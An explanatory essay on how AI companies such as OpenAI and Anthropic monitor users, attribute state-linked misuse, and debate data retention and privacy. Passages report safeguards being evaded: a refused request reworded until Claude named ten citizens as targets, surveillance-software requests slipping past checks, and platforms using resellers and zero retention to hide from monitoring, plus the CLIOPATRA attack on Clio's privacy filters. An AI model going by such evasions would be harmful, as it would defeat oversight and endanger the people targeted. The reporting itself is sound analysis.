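# AI Companies as Threat Intelligence and Attribution Bodies

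## What threat intelligence is and how AI companies came to produce it

Threat intelligence is analysed information about who is attacking or deceiving others, how they do it, and whom they target. An organisation gathers it so that others can defend themselves. Governments and security firms have produced it for decades. Since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, have produced it too. They search their own customers' activity for hackers, propagandists and scammers, try to identify them, close their accounts and publish the findings, sometimes naming a government as the sponsor.

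### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "threat actors" for the people and groups behind a threat. An indicator of compromise is a technical sign of an attack that is coming, under way or already over, such as the internet address of a server that controls malware, a suspicious domain name, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the subject line of a phishing email. Defenders can search their own systems for these signs. Analysts also record an actor's habits, such as the malware it prefers and the order of steps in its attacks. This information becomes intelligence once someone has checked and interpreted it well enough for another person to base a decision on it. Sharing it can let one organisation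 prevent attacks that another has detected.

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines the term almost the same way, but also includes attempts to affect political outcomes. These operations don't require breaking into computer systems, and the traces they leave are fake accounts, repeated hashtags and recycled pictures.

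Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an activity and, separately, who directed or paid for it. Evidence about the first seldom settles the second. Someone who types in Russian during Moscow office hours is probably in Russia, but that does not show who employs them. Analysts therefore distinguish state-sponsored activity, which a government directs or pays for, from state-linked activity, which merely has some connection to a government or serves its aims. They also rate their confidence in the judgement as low, moderate or high, depending on how well the evidence supports it.

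Companies do not use these terms uniformly. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiled five groups and described their state ties differently. It called one "a Russian military intelligence actor" and two "Chinese state-affiliated", said an Iranian group was "assessed to be connected" to the Revolutionary Guard, and described the last only as North Korean. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published the same day, grouped all five as "state-affiliated" and left out these differences.

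Names are not uniform either, because each firm chooses its own labels for the activity it sees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists seven names for a single Chinese group, including APT 1, Comment Crew and Byzantine Candor. Anthropic gives GTG numbers, for "Generative Threat Groups", to actors it has seen abusing AI. A firm that uses such a label is claiming only that certain pieces of activity belong together, and the people behind them may remain unknown.

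### From Mandiant to the AI companies

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) is the usual model for a private company publicly accusing a state. Mandiant, an American firm that organisations hired to respond to computer break-ins, had tracked one group of intruders through the networks of 141 victims since 2006. In 2010 it wrote that the Chinese government might authorise such activity, but that there was no way to determine to what extent. In *APT1*, it accused Unit 61398, a Chinese army unit in Shanghai.

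Mandiant used different evidence to locate the operators and to identify their employer. It had observed 1,905 sessions in which the operators logged in to their own attack servers. In 1,849 of them the keyboard was set to Simplified Chinese, and 817 of the 832 internet addresses they used led back to China. These records indicated that the operators were probably in China, but not who employed them. To identify the employer, Mandiant used public documents about the unit's mission, training requirements, special fibre-optic lines and address. It found that these fitted the group and concluded that APT1 was "likely government-sponsored". It acknowledged one alternative, which it thought unlikely, that a secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

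Earlier researchers had only hinted at Chinese culprits, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* remarked on how directly Mandiant pointed to the Chinese military. China called the report "groundless". Mandiant also published more than 3,000 indicators. It knew that this would shorten their useful life and teach the group to change its methods, but judged the exposure worth the loss.

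People immediately questioned Mandiant's motives. The firm sold consultancy to victims of these attacks, and its report appeared the week before RSA, a large security industry conference. Virus Bulletin's *Hundreds of APTs linked to Chinese Army department* (2013) considered whether the report was a publicity exercise and concluded that it was far too detailed for that. Detail is a fair reason to take a report seriously, but a detailed report can also be good for business.

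Social media companies were the other source of this tradition. After Russian operators ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election, Facebook and Twitter began to publish descriptions of the covert networks they removed. Because they owned the platforms, they could delete the accounts and see registration details and connections between accounts that outside researchers had to guess at. In August 2023, Meta, Facebook's parent company, attributed a large pro-China network that researchers call Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

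AI companies took both staff and methods from this work. Ben Nimmo, who became OpenAI's best-known investigator, came from Meta. In May 2024 both companies acted against the same Israeli firm, Stoic; Meta could see how its content was distributed, and OpenAI could see how it was drafted. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, while OpenAI described how the operation had used AI to write articles and comments and to invent the people who posted them.

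AI companies' own reporting had begun three months earlier, on February 14, 2024, with the joint disclosure by Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft was at the time tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 nation-state groups, and watching the servers and other infrastructure it associated with them. When it noticed activity that involved AI services, it told OpenAI, which found and closed the accounts. The AI evidence therefore added to attributions Microsoft had already made.

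The two companies' findings were modest. The Russian group, Forest Blizzard, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. The Chinese group Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine. Microsoft reported no significant attacks that used the models and said it published the findings because defenders should know about early, incremental moves. It also promised to notify other AI providers whenever it saw a threat actor on their services, and OpenAI promised to keep informing the public.

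### Who does the work now

OpenAI's investigators work in a team called Intelligence and Investigations, or I2. The company published collections of cases in February, June and October 2025. The June collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covered ten cases, including fake job applicants, covert propaganda, malware and a text-message scam. In the October collection, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

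OpenAI published more often in 2026, with at least four reports by October. After another broad collection in February, it turned to shorter reports on one or two operations each. These were *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* on October 8. Members of the I2 team also presented the June findings in a livestream on OpenAI's forum.

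Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team publishes less often and at greater length. It issued reports in March, August and November 2025, the last on an espionage campaign that it blamed on a suspected state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed ten months later. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and sorts its cases into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

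Google and Microsoft had large threat intelligence groups before they had AI products to monitor. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which includes the former Mandiant, has reported since January 2025 on misuse of the Gemini models. Microsoft Threat Intelligence covers AI among many other topics, and its most recent general study of how attackers use AI dates from March 2026.

### What an AI company can see

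A security firm usually investigates after a break-in, working backwards from what the intruder left behind. Mandiant, which never saw APT1's orders, estimated from the size of Unit 61398's main building (twelve storeys and 130,663 square feet) that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people worked for the unit.

Thirteen years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) took comparable figures from an operation's own status reports. A ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement had asked the model to polish these reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. They described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. In mid-October 2025 the same user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister, and the model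 refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to edit a status report that was plainly about the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onward, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Outside researchers might have found the hashtag, but they would not have had access to the plan the user had discussed with ChatGPT.

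This kind of evidence is unusually good on intentions but much weaker on results. People who write reports for their superiors have reasons to exaggerate the scale of their work. Most of the anti-Takaichi posts that OpenAI found had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. In the same report, OpenAI described a romance scam in Cambodia whose operators' inputs suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI said it could not verify either figure.

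Still, internal paperwork can lead investigators to operations that nobody had traced to their source, as with the campaign in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and that these updates revealed details of campaigns no one had previously attributed to Russia. In February 2024, investigators had used known actors to find accounts, whereas here OpenAI worked from the accounts towards the actors. It pointed to a possible successor of the Wagner Group's influence network but stopped short of a firm attribution, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

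AI companies can also see more of an attack now because attackers delegate more of the work to the models. The attackers behind the 2024 accounts asked the models questions, but in most of the hacking cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, the model carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. One actor, GTG-20006, whom Anthropic connects with Russian espionage, had automated much of its work, from registering domains and sending phishing emails to rebuilding its malware whenever a security product detected it. With this much automation, a company's logs are close to a complete record of the intrusion. Anthropic's investigators could identify more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted.

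An AI company also made the tool that its suspects misuse. It can train the model to refuse, which no security firm can do with an attacker's malware. But when it reports how much the model helped, it is assessing its own product. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new capabilities. Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and lone individuals. The two statements need not conflict, because models improved a good deal in between.

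The main limitation is that each company sees only its own platform. Many suspicious requests are for a translation, a website or a code fix, and whether they serve a crime depends on what happens elsewhere. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with a set of Korean-language accounts. Their activity overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix on attacks against South Korean embassies, and the language, working hours and themes fitted what the industry knows of North Korean hackers. OpenAI still declined to make its own attribution.

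The August 2026 case had a similar gap. OpenAI could show that people in Russia were using ChatGPT to promote a sham think tank, the International Burke Institute. Of 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A few real people in Israel also seemed to represent the institute, but OpenAI said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

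Companies can partly make up for this by reading one another's reports. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on an influence operation, and OpenAI recognised the actor behind it from an operation that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The actor had used both companies' models. Such comparisons depend on reports detailed enough for another company to recognise a former user.

The last difference between AI companies and security firms is that AI companies sometimes report on their competitors. Mandiant profited from fear of Chinese hackers, but it was not competing with the Chinese army. AI companies sometimes accuse Chinese AI companies of copying their models, and Anthropic includes these distillation cases in the same report as spying and fraud. Even a report on propaganda can involve the publisher's business interests. OpenAI needs data centres, and one of the two networks in its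 June 2026 report spread the claim that AI data centres were raising American families' electricity prices.

### The six steps

The work of these teams has six steps. First, a company records what users type and what the model returns, scans those records for abuse and lets staff read some of them. Second, it attributes the activity by deciding which accounts belong together and then, if the evidence allows, naming an operator and a sponsor. Third, it closes accounts, warns targets and passes information to other companies or the authorities. Fourth, it publishes its findings and decides how much of the evidence to show. Fifth, it faces the consequences, since an accused government or company can deny the charge or retaliate, and the company's own government may want to use the finding. Sixth, outsiders check the work if they can. Anyone with a suspect network could test Mandiant's 3,000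 indicators against it, but the prompts behind an AI company's attribution stay on the company's own servers.

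## Watching users: what is kept, flagged and read

An investigator can only study conversations that the company still has. The rest of the monitoring process, from the software that scans chats to the few employees who may read them, depends on what the company keeps and for how long.

### What the companies keep

Anthropic has different data retention rules for consumers and businesses. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a consumer's chats until the user deletes them, then erases them from its back-end systems within 30 days. If the user lets Anthropic train models on the chats, it may keep a copy without identifying details for up to five years. For organisations that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a default retention period of 30 days after each exchange.

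Anthropic may keep a chat longer if an automated system flags it as breaking the rules. It may then hold the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven, which lets investigators compare a new account with one from the previous year. The same periods apply to chats flagged by mistake, so an innocent chat can stay on file far longer than its author expects.

OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" on customers who use its models through their own software. The logs can include prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. By default, OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, but it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

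Thirty days of logs is short for an espionage case. If an operation runs for six months and isn't flagged until the end, the logs cover only the last month.

### Automated classifiers

The simplest automated check compares files with a list of known bad ones. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company filed 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026 about child abuse images it recognised by their digital fingerprints. It filed another 2,018 about unlisted images that a classifier had flagged.

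A classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of content is to break a rule. Some classifiers block a response immediately, and others mark the conversation for later review. Spies and propagandists mostly send new text that matches no list, so companies depend on classifiers to detect them.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looked for errors in Anthropic's classifiers by comparing their flags with a Claude model's ratings of how concerning conversations were. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, ordinary programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treated the Claude model's ratings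 as correct, so it is better for finding kinds of error than for measuring how common they are.

Harmless and harmful projects can produce the same requests, a harder problem that better classifiers would not solve. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to get European goods around trade controls. Each price enquiry, tender document and supplier search looked mundane. A network of fake dating apps gave Claude instructions that read like those of an ordinary companionship service. In an Iranian surveillance case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to build the surveillance software.

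A refusal does not always stop the work either. One Chinese user whom Anthropic connected with domestic security asked for a report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In a related case the model complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

### Why most alarms are false

State operators are so rare among users that even an excellent classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are state operators. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the operators and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 operators and about 100,000 innocent users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts will belong to an operator.

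A second, independent check might catch 90 percent of the operators and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the innocent users who reach it. That would leave about 891 operators and 100 innocent users flagged. About nine in ten flagged accounts would then belong to operators, but the two checks together would have missed 109 of the original thousand.

This only works if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both use similar models on the same text, they will often misjudge the same résumés. If the second check passed 10 percent of the false flags instead of 0.1 percent, about 10,000 innocent users would remain, and operators would make up only 8 percent of the list. A company therefore needs a different kind of second check, such as payment records or human review. But if people do all the second-stage checking, they have to look into 100,000 innocent accounts to find 990 operators.

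Heavy users are also more likely to be falsely flagged, because classifiers usually score conversations one at a time. If each conversation has a 0.1 percent chance of being falsely flagged, and errors are independent, an innocent person who has 1,000 conversations has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

### Summaries of many conversations

Checks on single conversations miss operations that spread their work over many accounts. Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to find these. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, Clio works in four main steps:

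1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups descriptions that have similar meanings.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title and a summary.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

This costs little. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for a run of 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices.

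Anthropic uses Clio both to study how people use Claude and to look for abuse. In its usage research, it discards groups with too few accounts and assures users that its employees cannot access raw conversations. When it looks for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy protections Anthropic advertises for Clio therefore apply mainly to research, while in safety work users depend on limits on who may see the results.

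In one safety run, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In both cases people reviewed the evidence first, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. The method is much less useful against a lone spy, since it detects patterns that recur across many conversations. It also cannot prove that a kind of abuse is absent.

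In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups each use it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only totals and summaries. When a summary describes prohibited activity, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules, so even the research version contributes somewhat to enforcement.

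*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on the protections of the research version, tested on a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats. In those tests, an outsider who already knew a few facts about a person and could add chats to the system could recover that person's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how practical the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

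Anthropic had also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London, whose testers could not re-identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit had not considered an attacker who knew about a study in advance and planted conversations to exploit it. One of them works for Google, a competitor, but the experiment supports their narrower point that a system can pass an audit and still leak if the auditors assume too weak an attacker.

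### Accounts, payments and places

Companies also look at information outside the conversation. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment details, along with each user's device type, time zone and internet address, from which the company can estimate a location. Such information can provide the independent evidence that a second check needs. It helped in the case of one account that had written a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the account's logins to connections also used by a group of already banned accounts.

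That account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Resellers exist partly because of Anthropic's own rules. The company does not offer Claude in certain countries, including China, and can ban accounts opened from them. This keeps some users out, but people there who still want Claude often go through intermediaries, which makes them harder to tell apart because intermediaries mix many customers' requests together and hide where they come from.

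It also gives Anthropic a simple reason to close an account without proving a harmful purpose. In two cases, Anthropic banned researchers studying venoms and toxins for evading the regional limits. Their work had a largely medical aim, and the biological classifier had let most of it through by design, because Anthropic had built the classifier to stop novices from obtaining known weapons.

Anthropic now requires some users to prove who they are. Its *Identity verification on Claude* tells individuals to have a physical government photo ID ready and says they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can access them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations,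 and never to train models.

PPC Land reported that biometric checks entered Anthropic's privacy policy for consumer accounts on July 8, 2026. Critics objected to the collection of facial geometry, which Illinois law counts as biometric data. A company that collects it without valid consent can owe between $1,000 and $5,000 each time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* described a security incident in which about 2,500 files connected with Persona were accessible on a US government-authorised system, though the sensitivity of the files was unclear. An identity check makes it harder for an owner to disown an account, but it does not show investigators who employs the owner or whether someone else is using the account.

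### When a person reads the chats

Human review is the last step, because users send millions of messages a day. When Anthropic retains business data from the use of its most capable models, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read conversations, for instance after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each reading. Anthropic's public enforcement figures include bans and appeals, but not the number of conversations its staff have read.

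Reviewers can notice context that a classifier does not assess. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The proposed work would have altered how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. The classifier had already blocked every related exchange, so an automated system might have taken no further action. But the application described civilian researchers who planned to work at a military institute, which persuaded Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

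### Customers whose data the companies do not keep

That platform had used a zero data retention service to hide what its customers were asking. Under zero data retention, an AI company processes each request and then discards the prompt and the response. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for this because they handle other people's secrets. Automated checks still run on each request as it arrives, but investigators have nothing to search afterwards. In this case, Anthropic could still observe the platform's developers because they were using Claude through other accounts. It banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with zero retention.

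On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended this exemption for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class and which include the generally available Claude Fable 5. It would now keep prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks, such as repeated attempts to get past a refusal or a long espionage campaign, become visible only across many requests.

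OpenAI agreed that risks from more capable models often do not show in a single prompt and response, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). But on August 19 it proposed a different solution, "Private Safety Processing", in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer keeps the data on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges. If it finds one, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert, and its staff cannot read the content. Without naming a company, the announcement criticised recent models whose makers required data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that this described Anthropic.

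Anthropic changed course two weeks later. Willing's (2026) *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported complaints from business customers that the June rule made Anthropic's best models hard to use with sensitive information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the data over a rolling period and sends any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observed that the customer has to deal with the alerts instead.

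As of November 2026, the new system was still reaching customers in phases. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026), 30-day retention remains the default for the Fable and Mythos models. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until they move to the new system. Anthropic still runs its immediate checks on these businesses' use, can enforce its rules against them, and can withdraw the arrangement.

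These compromises suit a company whose credentials someone has stolen, since it wants to know. They work less well when the customer is itself the threat, because an alert would warn it that it had been noticed. They also leave much less evidence for attribution. OpenAI could describe the campaign against Sanae Takaichi because it had the text of the user's plan and status reports. An alert's category and severity might justify closing an account, but an investigator could learn almost nothing from them about who was behind it or what they wanted.

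OpenAI allows itself exceptions to zero retention. It can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. But it must tell the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a suspect time to stop. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that people can review them.

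### What the ban figures show

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. The latest totals are from the July edition of its transparency page, and the earlier ones are from the January edition, also titled *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The rates in the last two rows are calculated from these totals.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
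| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day. People could not have investigated each account in depth, so software must have made most of the decisions or prepared them in bulk. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason or explain the increase. Resellers may account for a good part of it, since their services create thousands of accounts under false identities.

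Most of these bans have nothing to do with threat intelligence. Anthropic's listed reasons include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported places. By comparison, the two Iranian surveillance units in the September 2026 report had 16 accounts between them. The total number of bans is a poor measure of how much spying or propaganda Anthropic has stopped.

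It is also hard to estimate how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000, which is a rough minimum. There is no good reason to assume that the reversal rate among appeals applies to all bans, which would mean about 1.2 million mistakes. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts will probably open new ones instead of appealing, while a user with a genuine complaint has more reason to appeal. But some innocent users will give up, particularly as Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than normal. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

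The clearest change is that the success rate of appeals more than tripled, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed almost the same. This suggests that a larger share of the users banned in the 2026 wave were legitimate, though Anthropic may also have become more lenient. A random sample of bans, reviewed by people who did not know the original decision, would give a much better estimate of the error rate than appeals.

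### From suspicious acts to suspicious institutions

Most of the monitoring described so far starts with something a user did, but in the biology chapter of its September 2026 report, Anthropic mentioned a search that started with who the users were. The company reviewed 30 days of use that it connected with "adversarial state institutions" and counted about 35 separate research efforts. Most were everyday civilian science, though some could have served both peaceful and harmful ends.

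Anthropic argues for looking at users' institutions because its classifiers have limits. The same experiment can help to make a vaccine or a weapon, and the people running a capable weapons programme will not announce its purpose. Even their scientists may not know it. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. If neither the request nor the scientist can reveal the purpose, the employer is one of the few clues left. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology will require "account and institutional signals" and some data retention.

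The result of the sweep shows that this clue is weak by itself. If most of the 35 efforts were ordinary science, working for one of these institutions did not make a dangerous project likely, and someone still had to assess the research. Anthropic does not say which institutions it considers adversarial, who decides this, how it connected users with them or how many people's conversations it examined. Without these details, nobody outside the company can judge whether the search was proportionate. Users also cannot avoid such a search by following the usage policy, because "adversarial" describes relations between governments.

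Anthropic limited the harm from publishing its biology cases by withholding the names of the institutions and countries and by writing that it did not claim the scientists meant any harm. It also said that the actors in the five case studies had evaded its access controls, which broke a rule whatever their purpose. That is a reasonable ground for closing an account, but it has little bearing on whether the science was dangerous, because even harmless use of Claude in an unsupported country breaks the same rule.

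In the longer term, Anthropic proposes to offer the strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for verified users. Scientists would know about the check before they started work, which is fairer than searching their conversations afterwards. The proposal would not help researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve, unless the company changed that policy too.

### The privacy argument

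The first privacy objection is about consent. Users accept monitoring when they accept a company's terms, and Tamkin and colleagues describe safety runs of Clio as consistent with Anthropic's terms, policies and contracts. But much of what investigators read concerns people who never accepted those terms. The fake dating apps used Claude to talk to at least 25,000 victims, many of whom probably had no idea that an AI company was involved. In some of the sampled exchanges, victims disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Investigators had good reason to read a sample of these messages, because they needed some of them to understand the fraud, but that need does little to justify keeping them all.

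People may also stop asking sensitive questions if they think someone is watching. This could be a considerable loss, because people bring important problems to these systems. A Stanford University laboratory, one of the outside groups that used Anthropic Insights, found that over half of the conversations it studied involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, especially legal and financial questions. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in Anthropic. This chilling effect is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record.

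European data protection law raises a further difficulty. The earlier version of Anthropic's privacy policy relied on "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as its legal basis for detecting misuse. This basis allows a company to process personal data for a good reason unless the user's interests and rights outweigh that reason. Users can object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A narrow scan for malware should pass this test more easily than a search through the work of everyone who seems to belong to certain institutions.

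The same policy stated that Anthropic made no solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. At 63,000 bans a day, that statement is plausible only if losing an account does not count as a significant effect. That may be true for someone who just chats with Claude, but it is much harder to defend for someone whose business depends on it.

The companies reply that most conversations never reach a human reader, that they restrict and record staff access, and that some serious abuse cannot be detected without stored data. The last point is sound, because OpenAI and Anthropic both found patterns across conversations that single messages would not have revealed, and the virology platform shows that people exploit zero retention. But the need to compare conversations does not determine who should hold them, and both companies have now designed systems that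 compare them while the customer keeps control of the data.

They designed these systems for businesses. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. Individual subscribers had no comparable leverage, and the June retention rule still applies to them.

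## Working out who is behind an account

The account details and conversations a company keeps rarely prove who was typing, let alone who ordered or paid for the work. Investigators have to work this out in steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

### The ladder of attribution

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) illustrates the problem with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The attack comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman, but a man in Greece has hijacked it. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, a Russian security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco facility, but neither of them mentioned hacking.

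Lin distinguishes between the machine that carried out an attack, the person who launched it and the party ultimately responsible. Technical traces can lead to Karen's computer and perhaps to George's, and other evidence may show that George was at the keyboard. Even an investigator who knew about the dinner would still have to judge whether a complaint to a friend made the Russian state responsible, which is partly a legal and political question.

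AI companies need slightly more levels of attribution, because one user can open many accounts and a government can hire a firm to do its work.

| Rung | What the investigator claims | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Someone used this account for the harmful activity | Conversations and uploaded files |
| Cluster of accounts | The same actor runs these accounts | Shared payments, connections, programs or instructions |
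| Person | This individual was at the keyboard | Identity records and matching public profiles |
| Organisation | The person did the work for this body | Internal documents, employment records, office locations |
| Directing state | A government ordered, led or paid for the work | Orders, contracts, payments, intercepted messages |

Uncertainty usually grows towards the bottom of this table. Rid and Buchanan (2014) explain in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that technical traces can often show how an intruder got in, whereas working out the motive means testing competing hypotheses. Additional kinds of sources help most with the later questions. In the Moonlight Maze case, a series of break-ins at US agencies that came to light in 1998, American investigators combined digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked past aerial images of suspected buildings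 for recently installed communications equipment. The combined evidence allowed them to blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI company may be able to read an operator's plans, but it has no comparable way to learn what a ministry told a contractor by phone.

Investigators group accounts into a cluster by looking for features that strangers would be unlikely to share. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 accounts to produce fake news in support of the Awami League, a political party. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions, a pattern two unrelated users are unlikely to share by chance. A shared VPN address is much weaker evidence, because a commercial VPN sends many customers' traffic through the same address.

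Linking a person to an organisation takes a different kind of evidence. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, investigated a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping but did not show where he worked. Hartley also found an online photo album with a folder named "office", and used its pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings to identify the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Security firms disagree about the value of such research into individuals, and Rid and Buchanan found FireEye and Kaspersky more sceptical than others.

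Linking an organisation to a state also requires separate evidence. The US intelligence agencies' *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017) treats whether a foreign government had a role in ordering or leading an operation as a separate question. In a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, Anthropic linked the operator to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. A file of standing instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. In the Bangladeshi case, all the content favoured one party, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded it.

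### What a confidence level means

The usual vocabulary for uncertainty comes from American intelligence. In *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that analysts call ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for the agencies it oversees. The directive distinguishes between likelihood, which is how probable something is, and confidence, which is how well the evidence and reasoning support that estimate. It defines seven bands of likelihood, including "roughly even chance" (45 to 55 percent), "likely" (55 to 80 percent), and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). It forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. It also directs analysts to state important assumptions and assess plausible alternatives.

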